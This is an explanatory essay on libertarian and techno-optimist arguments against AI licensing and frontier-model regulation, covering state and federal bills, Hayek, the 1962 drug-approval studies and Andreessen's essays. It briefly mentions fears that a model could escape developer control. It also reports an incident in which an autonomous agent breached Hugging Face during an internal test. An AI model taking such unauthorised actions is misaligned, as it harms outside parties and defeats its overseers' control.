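# Libertarian and techno-optimist opposition to AI licensing and frontier-model regulation

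## What is being opposed, and who opposes it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and the European Union have written laws and bills aimed at the few companies that build them. They worry mainly that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks on a large scale, or could escape its developer's control. Libertarian and free-market think tanks oppose many of these measures, as do some technology investors who call themselves techno-optimists. These investors believe that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that slowing it does serious harm.

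Libertarian and techno-optimist critics object first to licensing, which forbids anyone to develop or release a model without a government permit. Most also oppose legal duties that apply once a model's training computation reaches a fixed amount, and broad liability for developers. They generally prefer to apply existing law to people who misuse AI. The regulatory proposals are easy to confuse because one bill may combine several of them and writers on both sides use the word "licensing" loosely.

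### The instruments

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, published an unusually plain licensing proposal on 1 October 2026. Her National AI Charter Act would bar any AI company valued at $1 billion or more from doing business without the consent of Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. Jayapal modelled the idea on the oversight of national banks. So far she has released a framework but no bill text, and the framework does not define "AI company".

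Pre-approval applies to the model instead of the company: a model must pass a government review before release. Mike Sexton (2026) proposes this for frontier models in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way. A model that failed would stay off the market. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require testing before release, but not approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department, would do the testing. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline.

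Other proposals would let a company release a model without asking permission but give officials a way to step in. Under the draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed to members of Congress in October, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government would therefore have to make its case first, rather than the company, as under a licence.

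A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

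The same California law is the standard example of a duty to publish. Large developers must post a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and must publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a foreseeable risk that a model will play a material part in a single event that kills or badly injures over 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the findings, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

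Developer liability legally requires a model's maker to pay for harm done by the model or with it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills now before Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act. They would let victims of hacking by AI agents (software that acts without constant human supervision) sue the agents' operators and developers. Liability is an ex post rule, which applies after harm has occurred, while licences, publication duties and audits are ex ante rules, which apply before any harm.

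### Why a disclosure law is not a licence

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish required information, lying about its compliance or hiding an incident, but it cannot block a model's release. In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a company complies with the Act and has adequate internal controls, then reports the findings. The company does not need the auditor's approval to launch a model.

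New York comes closer to licensing. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the statement's contents as the company's identity, contact details and ownership. The requirement is therefore a registration of companies, with a fee to cover the department's costs. The statement contains nothing about what the model can do, so officials can't use it to judge whether the model is safe.

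Supporters of regulation often pass over this difference. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, a Brookings Institution commentary by David Beier and MacCarthy (2026), presents "audits and licensing" as a single emerging consensus. It starts with the Illinois audit requirement and, a paragraph later, moves to a regime in which every frontier model would need a government licence, which Illinois does not require. The licence they propose would be mild, since applications would count as approved after a set time, as in American merger review.

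Opponents can also treat different kinds of regulation alike. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the state's Senate leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate. Critics can object to such a bill because of its cost or because fifty states might write fifty versions, but these objections are separate from the one against permits, and evidence about permits does not settle them.

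### From Altman's testimony to December 2026

Licensing entered the American debate through the AI industry. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke licences. That September the subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. It never became law. Altman later changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

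The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to Legal 500's *Global AI Regulation* (2026), significant enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. If the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it, test it with simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, secure the model and report serious incidents. The developer does not need a permit to launch the model, but the European Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

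The first major fight was over SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Even this bill did not require a licence, though its critics did not always make that clear. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. On 29 September 2025, he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

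New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and signed the final version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first American law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Its first duties also begin in January 2027, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine judges in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states' laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because no large developer will stay out of all three states.

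Congress has produced many proposals in 2026 and no statute:

- In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state rules for three years. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which combines audits with an emergency power to suspend a model.
- In September Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe releases, though they had published no text, as Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
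- The same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.
- In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed independent audits to verify federal safeguards before developers release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

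As of the start of December 2026, no federal or state statute in the United States requires a permit to release a model. The lawyer Jonathan Tam surveyed the federal proposals in November in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* and found that none had become law. The nearest thing to a working pre-approval system is in China, where companies must complete a security assessment and a filing before offering many generative AI services to the public. The US government did, however, use export controls to suspend Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, and Beier and MacCarthy call the administration's practice a secretive, ad hoc licensing system.

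Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for binding rules, but President Trump can still veto them. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stronger regulation, thinks it would be hard to find that many votes for a strong bill at today's level of concern.

### The case for licensing

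The argument for requiring a permit begins with harms that courts cannot put right afterwards. Liability makes whoever caused the damage pay for it, but this works only if the victims can still benefit from the money and the company has enough of it. A man-made epidemic might kill the victims and do more damage than the company could pay for. Sexton concedes that such catastrophes are still theoretical, but argues that the capabilities behind them are already real, especially in cyberattacks.

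*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, set out what became the standard argument for regulating frontier models. Its authors included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper described three problems that make checks before release more valuable than remedies afterwards. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and may be discovered only after release. Safeguards on a deployed model are hard to maintain because users keep finding ways around them. And a model can spread too widely to be recalled once someone steals or publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one of the stronger options. It acknowledged that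 such rules could slow innovation and favour established firms.

A second argument concerns knowledge. The developer runs the tests and sees the results long before outsiders do, and it has a commercial reason to launch. Requiring it to publish reports narrows that gap less than one might hope. Khan observes that under OpenAI's blueprint the company would write its own safety framework and report and decide what to redact, while the yearly audit would test only whether it had followed the framework. If that is right, a regulator who must approve a launch can obtain information that a reader of published reports cannot.

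Another argument for licensing is that the current system is fragile. American developers submit models to CAISI voluntarily, and the executive order of June 2026 did not change that. Sexton complains that a company can withdraw whenever testing becomes inconvenient, and that CAISI's $15 million budget would not pay for systematic testing even if every company stayed. This argument seems the hardest to answer, because it does not depend on any forecast of what models will be able to do. However, it does not fully justify licensing, because a law could make testing compulsory and leave the release decision to the company, as OpenAI proposes.

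Other parts of the memo are weaker. Sexton cites cars, medicines and nuclear energy as products that the United States vets before public use. This is true of medicines and reactors but not of cars, at least for crash safety, because American manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal standards and the regulator checks vehicles already on sale. He also says that the aim is not to give government a standing veto, but a rule that keeps failed models off the market is a veto, however carefully Congress defines the grounds for it. He is more persuasive on the drawbacks, admitting that agencies can take years over decisions that AI companies need in months, and that a White House could abuse the power.

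The most alarming incident of 2026 also fits the case for licensing imperfectly. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A permit for release would have come too late, so only a far more intrusive licence to develop models could have covered it.

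### The opponents

The Cato Institute in Washington is the best-known libertarian think tank in the United States, and it bases its objections on individual liberty and limited government. The R Street Institute, also in Washington, favours free markets but is more pragmatic about what legislators might pass. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University in Virginia works mainly through academic economics. Adam Thierer, probably the most prolific author in this camp, moved from Mercatus to R Street in 2022 and continued to make much of the same argument there. The Competitive Enterprise Institute campaigns against regulation across the economy, including AI, while the much younger Abundance Institute, based in Utah, concentrates on emerging technologies.

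Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, invests in AI companies and so stands to gain or lose from the rules it argues about. It speaks for what it calls Little Tech, meaning start-ups rather than the largest firms, and backs its views with lobbying and campaign money on a scale no think tank can match.

Some of their allies are not libertarians. The Center for Data Innovation belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which wants government to spend heavily on research and support domestic industry. The center resists frontier rules because it expects them to make the United States lose its technical lead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, mostly wants one set of rules for the whole country. Kate Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*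 that the association's president, Matt Schruers, told a conference on 1 December that overriding state law was not an aim in itself. The leading developers do not consistently side with any of these groups. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both endorsed the Illinois audit law.

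## The free-market case: innovation without prior permission

The think-tank case against licensing is much older than frontier models. Most of it would apply to any new technology, though some steps fit AI much better than others. The argument is roughly that officials cannot know in advance what an invention will be good for or how people will adapt to it. People find out by trying things, including things that fail. On this view, a rule that makes inventors ask first deprives society of knowledge as well as products, so the burden should be on officials to show why an experiment must stop, not on inventors to show that it is safe. Proponents add that if someone does get hurt, courts and agencies can apply existing laws.

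### Hayek and what a regulator can know

The first step in the argument comes from the Austrian-born economist Hayek (1945), who opposed central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of openings that will be gone next week. Statistics lose such detail because they combine things that differ in location and quality. A central board would therefore decide on poor information, so Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needed to know about everyone else from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it.

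Opponents of licensing compare an office that reviews general-purpose models to the central board. The office would have to judge a product whose own developer cannot list its uses.

The comparison is looser than it looks. Hayek was writing about how a whole economy allocates its resources, and he allowed that well-chosen experts might command scientific knowledge better than anyone else, though he thought choosing them would be hard. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is much closer to a scientific question than to the local knowledge of Hayek's shipper. His argument is therefore stronger against officials who try to estimate a model's benefits than against officials who test it for one dangerous capability. Prices also weaken the comparison, because buyers and sellers of tin bear the cost of its scarcity, but the price of a model subscription does not include the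 risk to people who never bought one unless the law makes the developer pay for it.

### Who has to prove what

Thierer (2016) turned this outlook into a rule for technology policy in *Permissionless Innovation*. Permissionless innovation means that people may try out new technologies and business models by default, and society deals with any problems as they appear. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which the law restricts an innovation until its developers can prove it will do no harm.

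His main authority is the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned in 1988 against "trial without error". Wildavsky reasoned that if people must know how something will turn out before they try it, they can do nothing at all. He also argued that new products often replace more dangerous old ones, so a society that makes experiments harder keeps its existing hazards for longer.

Thierer therefore concludes that anyone who wants to restrict an experiment bears the burden of proof and should meet it with a benefit-cost analysis. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reprints a passage from his 2020 book comparing innovators to defendants, whom the law presumes innocent. He makes an exception when there is a compelling reason to rule out trial and error. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, which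 became safe only because people learned from failures. Aviation is an awkward example. The federal government has certified new aircraft since the 1920s, so manufacturers learned from crashes under a permit system.

Critics complain that the choice between these two principles is false. Rosner and Bakir, in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, argue that some policymakers in the United States and Britain present precaution as Luddism to advance a libertarian agenda. They define precaution more modestly, as acting on possible future harms before anyone is fully certain of them. This seems a fairer description of the licensing proposals now in Washington. Sexton, for example, wants to test frontier models for particular dangers, not to make developers prove that their models will never hurt anyone.

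The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, and before a model's release the developer holds most of the evidence. Thierer wants policymakers to have clear evidence of actual, not hypothetical, harm before they restrict a technology. That is reasonable for drones or home rentals, but nobody could meet the standard for a kind of disaster that has never happened, however likely it was.

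### Two errors, one of them invisible

A regulator who reviews products before sale can err by approving a harmful one or by holding back a good one. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist David Seidman explained why governments treat these mistakes so differently. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, newspapers can photograph the victims and Congress can investigate the decision. But a patient who dies while a better drug is still in testing usually doesn't know it exists, and neither does his family.

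Alexander Schmidt, who ran the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s, told Congress that he could not find one hearing in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug. Hearings that criticised approvals were so common that the agency had not tried to count them. Officials in that position can protect themselves by waiting. FDA staff told Seidman in interviews that a single official, who distrusted the companies and thought doctors already had enough drugs, was able to block new heart medicines, and that the agency approved none between 1968 and 1972. According to an article in the Cato Institute's archive, new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain between 1963 and 1973, but the FDA approved none of them.

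This part of the argument applies quite well to AI. If an agency held back a model for six months, nobody could name the patients or programmers the model would have helped, and no senator would hold a hearing for them.

But overlooking invisible victims can also lead to too little regulation. Seidman notes that society will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner and rather little, per life saved, on making mines safer. People who might die in a future AI disaster are as anonymous today as the patients who miss out on a drug. The bias he describes could lead legislators to do too little before such a disaster, and would probably lead them to do too much after one.

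### New drugs after 1962

The best-known attempt to measure the invisible error concerns American drug law. From 1938, companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it, and the agency had a limited time to object. Marc Law of the University of Vermont gives a respectable economic reason for some rule of this kind, which is that buyers of food and drugs often cannot judge what they are getting, so market forces alone may not reward quality. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's deadline, and gave the agency control over human trials.

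Congress acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market because she thought the tests inadequate. But the manufacturer had already given American doctors over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and ten women who took them had babies with birth defects. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had never rejected thalidomide and was still reviewing it, and cites two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it out. They may be right about the rules, but this does less to support the case against prior approval, because the requirement to wait for the FDA kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies until the reports from Europe arrived.

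Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, examined how the 1962 amendments affected the supply of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula that nobody has marketed before) a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The fall might have had other causes, so Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a model of what would have happened without the law. He assumed that companies want a stock of drugs that suits the size of the market, and that each year they close part of the gap between their current stock and that target. He estimated market size from earlier prescriptions and spending on doctors. The model explained about 80% of the variation from 1948 to 1962, though with only 15 observations. For the years after the amendments,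 it predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was lower by an average of 25, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

Fewer new drugs would be a good thing if the missing ones were useless, and most of the paper deals with this possibility. If advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they should have bought less of each new drug as they gained experience with it. Peltzman found that demand hardly fell over four years. He then compared this market evidence with expert judgments, which were mixed. Drugs from after 1962 were no more likely than older ones to be on the lists of medicines that public assistance programmes in Illinois and California would pay for. But evaluations by the American Medical Association suggested that the later drugs were better. On a deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 were of doubtful value or had a cheaper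 alternative, against 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. This did not change Peltzman's conclusion, because patients had spent so little on the doubtful drugs.

His final estimate, for 1970, had three parts:

- Patients lost benefits worth $300 million to $400 million a year because companies introduced fewer new drugs.
- They paid about $50 million more because established drugs faced less competition.
- They saved at most about $140 million on ineffective drugs, and only $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing such drugs anyway.

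He compared the net effect to a tax of 5% to 10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on medicines each year.

The reaction in Washington was hostile. Seidman describes hearings in 1973 at which the FDA objected that the decline had begun before 1962. This was true, but the model already accounted for it. New drugs had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and the size of the market explained nearly all of that drop. Some later critics were less careful and compared 50 new drugs a year in 1955–60 with 17 in 1965–70, which makes the law look worse by leaving out the bad years just before the amendments. An article from the Cato Institute repeats their comparison.

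The FDA's better objection was that only important drugs should count, and that their number had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the agency's idea of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, demanded that he name one valuable drug Americans could not get. Peltzman declined to build his case on examples because he was not a pharmacologist, but he mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Further side effects of these drugs emerged after they were introduced in Britain, which shows how hard it is to tell the two errors apart at the time.

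William Wardell, a pharmacologist, added medical detail by comparing the drugs available in the two countries. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew the claim that Americans were missing nothing. He accepted that the legal standards caused a lag but opposed repealing them. Wardell told the Senate that the agency had improved markedly in two and a half years. The size of the net effect remained unsettled, and an economist on the staff of a government review panel thought the evidence too weak for any firm judgement about consumer welfare.

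Newer evidence supports the general claim that speed is valuable. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that after regulators began easing generic drug approval in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. It also reports that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Regulators still reviewed those vaccines before the public received them, so the vaccine case supports faster approval rather than no approval.

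The same limit applies to the original study, and free-market writers give it too little attention. Peltzman compared a system of prior approval with a stricter one. Both before and after 1962, companies had to satisfy the FDA that a drug was safe, so his figures are little evidence of what would happen if nobody needed permission. He also left safety to a separate study and called his original analysis inadequate for unusually harmful drugs, which are the ones that matter for a comparison with catastrophic risk. In the separate study, he found no significant safety benefit so far and suggested that Americans might do better to risk more disasters like thalidomide in return for faster cures. As Seidman says, that calculation was highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters to expect under either law.

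Opponents of licensing face another problem when they cite the drug studies. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Daniel Castro rejects the comparison with the FDA altogether. He argues that drugs are physical substances that enter the body, while AI models are information products, closer to software or publishing. If he is right, the drug studies are poor evidence against AI licensing as well as poor precedent for it, though I would not dismiss them entirely.

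 They still show that delay has real costs, and that officials have little reason to count them.

### When is a review worth the delay?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a new model would bring its users $24 billion of benefits a year, so a three-month review would cost them $6 billion. Suppose also that the model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and that the review would catch the danger half the time. The review then has a 0.5% chance of preventing the disaster, so its expected saving is 0.5% of the damage.

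| Damage if the disaster happens | Expected saving from the review | Cost of the delay | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | $6 billion | No |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $6 billion | No |
| $1.2 trillion | $6 billion | $6 billion | Break-even |
| $2 trillion | $10 billion | $6 billion | Yes |

Whether the review is justified therefore depends on how bad the worst case is. Someone who expects nothing worse than a serious cyberattack should oppose the review, while someone who agrees with them about everything else but fears an engineered pandemic should probably support it. The damage in the first row is close to the minimum property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53. At that level, a three-month hold would be far too expensive, but a duty to publish a report might still be worthwhile because it causes much less delay.

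The break-even point also depends on the chance of disaster and the length of the review. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, the damage has to reach $12 trillion for the review to pay for itself. If the review takes one month, $400 billion is enough. The calculation also assumes that a blocked model stays blocked. Castro doubts this because foreign developers will keep releasing models that anyone can download. In that case, a review would prevent fewer than half of the disasters.

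### Existing law and the internet analogy

Free-market writers add that AI would still be subject to the law without licensing. Thierer told a House subcommittee in 2025 that American law already covers harms from AI through rules on deceptive practices, civil rights, product recalls and defective products, and through the common law. He cited the heads of four federal enforcement agencies, who had said under President Biden that their powers applied to automated systems, and the attorney general of Massachusetts, who had said the same about state law.

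This argument is persuasive for the harms these laws were written to address, since they apply to a lender that discriminates whether or not it uses AI. It is less persuasive for frontier risks, because a recall order cannot retrieve model weights that thousands of people have already copied.

He argued in his testimony that Congress let the internet be "born free" in the 1990s, and that by 2022 the American digital economy had over $4 trillion of gross output and 8.9 million jobs, while Europe regulated its technology companies into decline. He feared that the states, which had introduced over 1,000 AI bills in less than five months, would make the country lose this advantage. He asked Congress for a "learning period", a moratorium on state and local rules that interfere with the national AI market. Under his proposal, states could still pass laws that applied to all technologies alike.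 The House committee had put such a moratorium into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, drafted a narrower version that would last three years. During that time, states would need a waiver to license developers or require safety tests of advanced models. They could still enforce general laws and regulate how schools, hospitals and police forces use AI.

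Thierer offered two precedents for a moratorium, and neither quite fits. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from singling out the internet for taxes, which is very different from limiting safety regulation. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 limited federal rules on commercial human spaceflight, but mainly those meant to protect the people on board, who had accepted the risk. Companies still needed federal permission to launch, because a rocket can fall on people who haven't accepted that risk.

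The internet analogy is strongest when applied to AI's benefits. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Cato policy analyst Juan Londono observes that no lawmaker or regulator thirty years ago foresaw online commerce or the many small businesses that depend on it. Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, compares predicting AI's course in 2026 with predicting the internet's in 1996. Both are surely right that a regulator in 1996 would have missed most of what made the internet valuable.

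Light regulation is not the only possible explanation for America's success. The country also had deep capital markets, leading universities and a huge domestic market with one language. The internet's history is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because an early website could help someone build a weapon only if the site's author already knew how. Unpredictability is also a reason for some caution, since people who cannot foresee a technology's uses cannot foresee all its dangers.

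### Cato's programme

In June 2026, Huddleston restated the four principles for AI policy that she had set out for Cato in 2023. Under these principles, policymakers should first check whether existing regulation covers a concern. They should also prevent a patchwork of state laws, improve education about AI to ease worries about jobs and misinformation, and place safeguards on the government's own use of data and AI. None of the four deals directly with a disaster caused by a frontier model, although she accepts that cybersecurity and some other problems may need specific rules.

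Other free-market groups want much the same. In *The White House Got AI Right. Congress Could Still Get It Wrong*, Longe (2026), who works at the James Madison Institute in Florida, welcomed the administration's plan to rely on existing agencies and override burdensome state laws without creating a new AI regulator. He also praised regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules. Longe compares a single rulebook for all AI to one that covers both electricity generation and toasters. The comparison is a good argument against treating every use of AI alike, but a weaker one against special rules for frontier developers, because governments already regulate power stations separately from toasters, and the United States requires a licence to run a nuclear plant.

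In 2026, Cato prefers voluntary testing for frontier models. When some officials suggested in May that the White House should regulate AI like a drug, Londono proposed in the Washington Examiner relying instead on developers' existing agreements with CAISI, which he described as an early alert system. Castro wants Congress to give the centre more money and fears that compulsory approval would politicise technical decisions.

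This is a larger concession than it may seem, because if government experts can learn something useful from a model before its release, the problem of dispersed knowledge does not rule out testing. The remaining dispute is whether companies may refuse the test or ignore the result. Voluntary agreements do not resolve Sexton's complaint that a developer can leave when testing becomes inconvenient.

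In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written after the November elections, Londono (2026) argued that the threat of a presidential veto could favour moderate legislation. He sees room for a law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation, so Cato is not calling for inaction.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can still correct it, as when a company withdraws a bad drug or patches faulty software. No one can reverse an epidemic this way, so if a frontier model could help to start one, the argument goes, society cannot wait for the first failure and learn from it.

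Thierer accepts part of this objection. He notes that governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and he would allow at least a light form of precaution where a threat is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His principle could therefore permit a licence for frontier models if they pose a threat of that kind. An engineered epidemic would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about how immediate the threat is.

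He also suggests that precaution makes sense when harm is highly probable, a condition that is hard to reconcile with the benefit-cost analysis he recommends. In the example above, the disaster has only a 1% chance, but with $2 trillion at stake the review is still worth its cost. A defender of his position has to give up the condition or explain why a small chance of an enormous loss should not count.

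A second reply is that precaution creates risks of its own. Thierer quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says it makes no sense to avert one catastrophe by taking steps that create another. Frazier applies this to AI, arguing that defenders need advanced models to detect deepfakes and cyberattacks, so a country that slows its developers may leave itself exposed. The argument is strong in cybersecurity, where the tool that finds a flaw also helps repair it. It is weaker in biology, because a defender who learns of a new pathogen still has to make and distribute a vaccine.

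Frazier also argues that regulatory mistakes can be as hard to reverse as technological ones. Early rules may entrench the companies best able to comply with them. Because inventions build on one another, slower progress today means fewer discoveries later, and laws without an expiry date tend to stay in force. The 1962 drug amendments support this last point, since the FDA admitted the lag and still opposed repeal. But a legislature can repeal a bad law, and the expiry dates and regular reviews Frazier recommends would suit a licence as well as any other rule. Congress could limit a licensing law to three years, the same term he proposes for his moratorium.

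## The techno-optimist case: growth, start-ups and rivalry with China

Techno-optimists expect AI to be extraordinary, whereas the think-tank argument would apply even if it turned out to be a fairly ordinary technology. They think AI could be the best thing people have ever made, and they oppose licensing mainly because every month of delay would mean losing large benefits. Marc Andreessen, who helped create one of the first popular web browsers before he became an investor, set out this view in two essays in 2023. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has since turned it into a programme for Congress.

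### Intelligence, growth and the cost of delay

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that if AI gives everyone more intelligence, almost every part of life should improve. He says thousands of studies have found that more intelligent people do better in almost everything, from health and income to raising children, and he credits human intelligence with creating science, medicine and modern industry. With AI, he predicts, every child would have an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist an assistant, and productivity would rise fast enough to begin a new era of prosperity. He therefore calls the spread of AI a moral obligation. The essay came out on 6 June 2023, three weeks after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

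The first step is weaker than it looks, because people with more ability than their neighbours tend to earn more partly by beating them to jobs, and that part of the advantage would vanish if everyone had the same help. The historical argument is better, though Andreessen exaggerates it. He claims that living standards have risen 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, while economic historians' estimates of income per person suggest a rise closer to tens of times. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objects that it lists the successes of human intelligence but omits the weapons it has produced.

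That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen restated the argument in terms of growth. He argues that economies grow through rising population, greater use of natural resources or better technology. Populations are falling across the developed world and resources are limited, so only technology can keep growth going forever. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", so in his view anyone who slows technology slows everything else that people value.

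He supports this with an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, while the public gets the rest. If that holds for AI, a company whose launch is delayed loses about a fiftieth of what society loses. But Nordhaus estimated an average, and one AI company might keep far more or far less. Developers also don't bear most of the harm their products do to strangers, so the gap between private and public interests can be an argument for regulation as well as against it.

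Andreessen's most extreme claim is that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" if they happen because it was slowed down. He argues that AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics, so people will die if it is delayed. Even if his forecasts are right, this is not murder, because a legislator who holds back a model to check it for danger is not trying to kill anyone. If every failure to save people were murder, an investor who backed a video game instead of a malaria vaccine would also be guilty. Delay can still cause deaths, however, and the history of drug approval supports this milder claim.

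Whether the milder claim justifies opposing delay depends on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cause a million deaths because cures arrived later. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing everyone also amounts to a million deaths on average. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If the delay caused ten million deaths, it would have to cut the risk by more than 1 in 800. Anyone who rules out delay because it would cause deaths has to show that the risk of extinction is very close to zero, or that waiting would hardly reduce it.

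### Fears of extinction

Andreessen argues that the risk is close to zero. In the June essay he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. Billions of years of evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, he says, but AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific because the people who hold it offer no testable hypothesis.

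Andreessen spends much of the rest of the essay on his critics. He compares them to an apocalyptic cult, urges readers to discount researchers who earn a living from AI risk, and accuses chief executives who ask for regulation of wanting protection from competitors. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, complains that he psychoanalyses his critics instead of answering them. Jacobs agrees, though he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. He also points out that Andreessen credits AI with infinite compassion early in the essay and later describes it as mere code.

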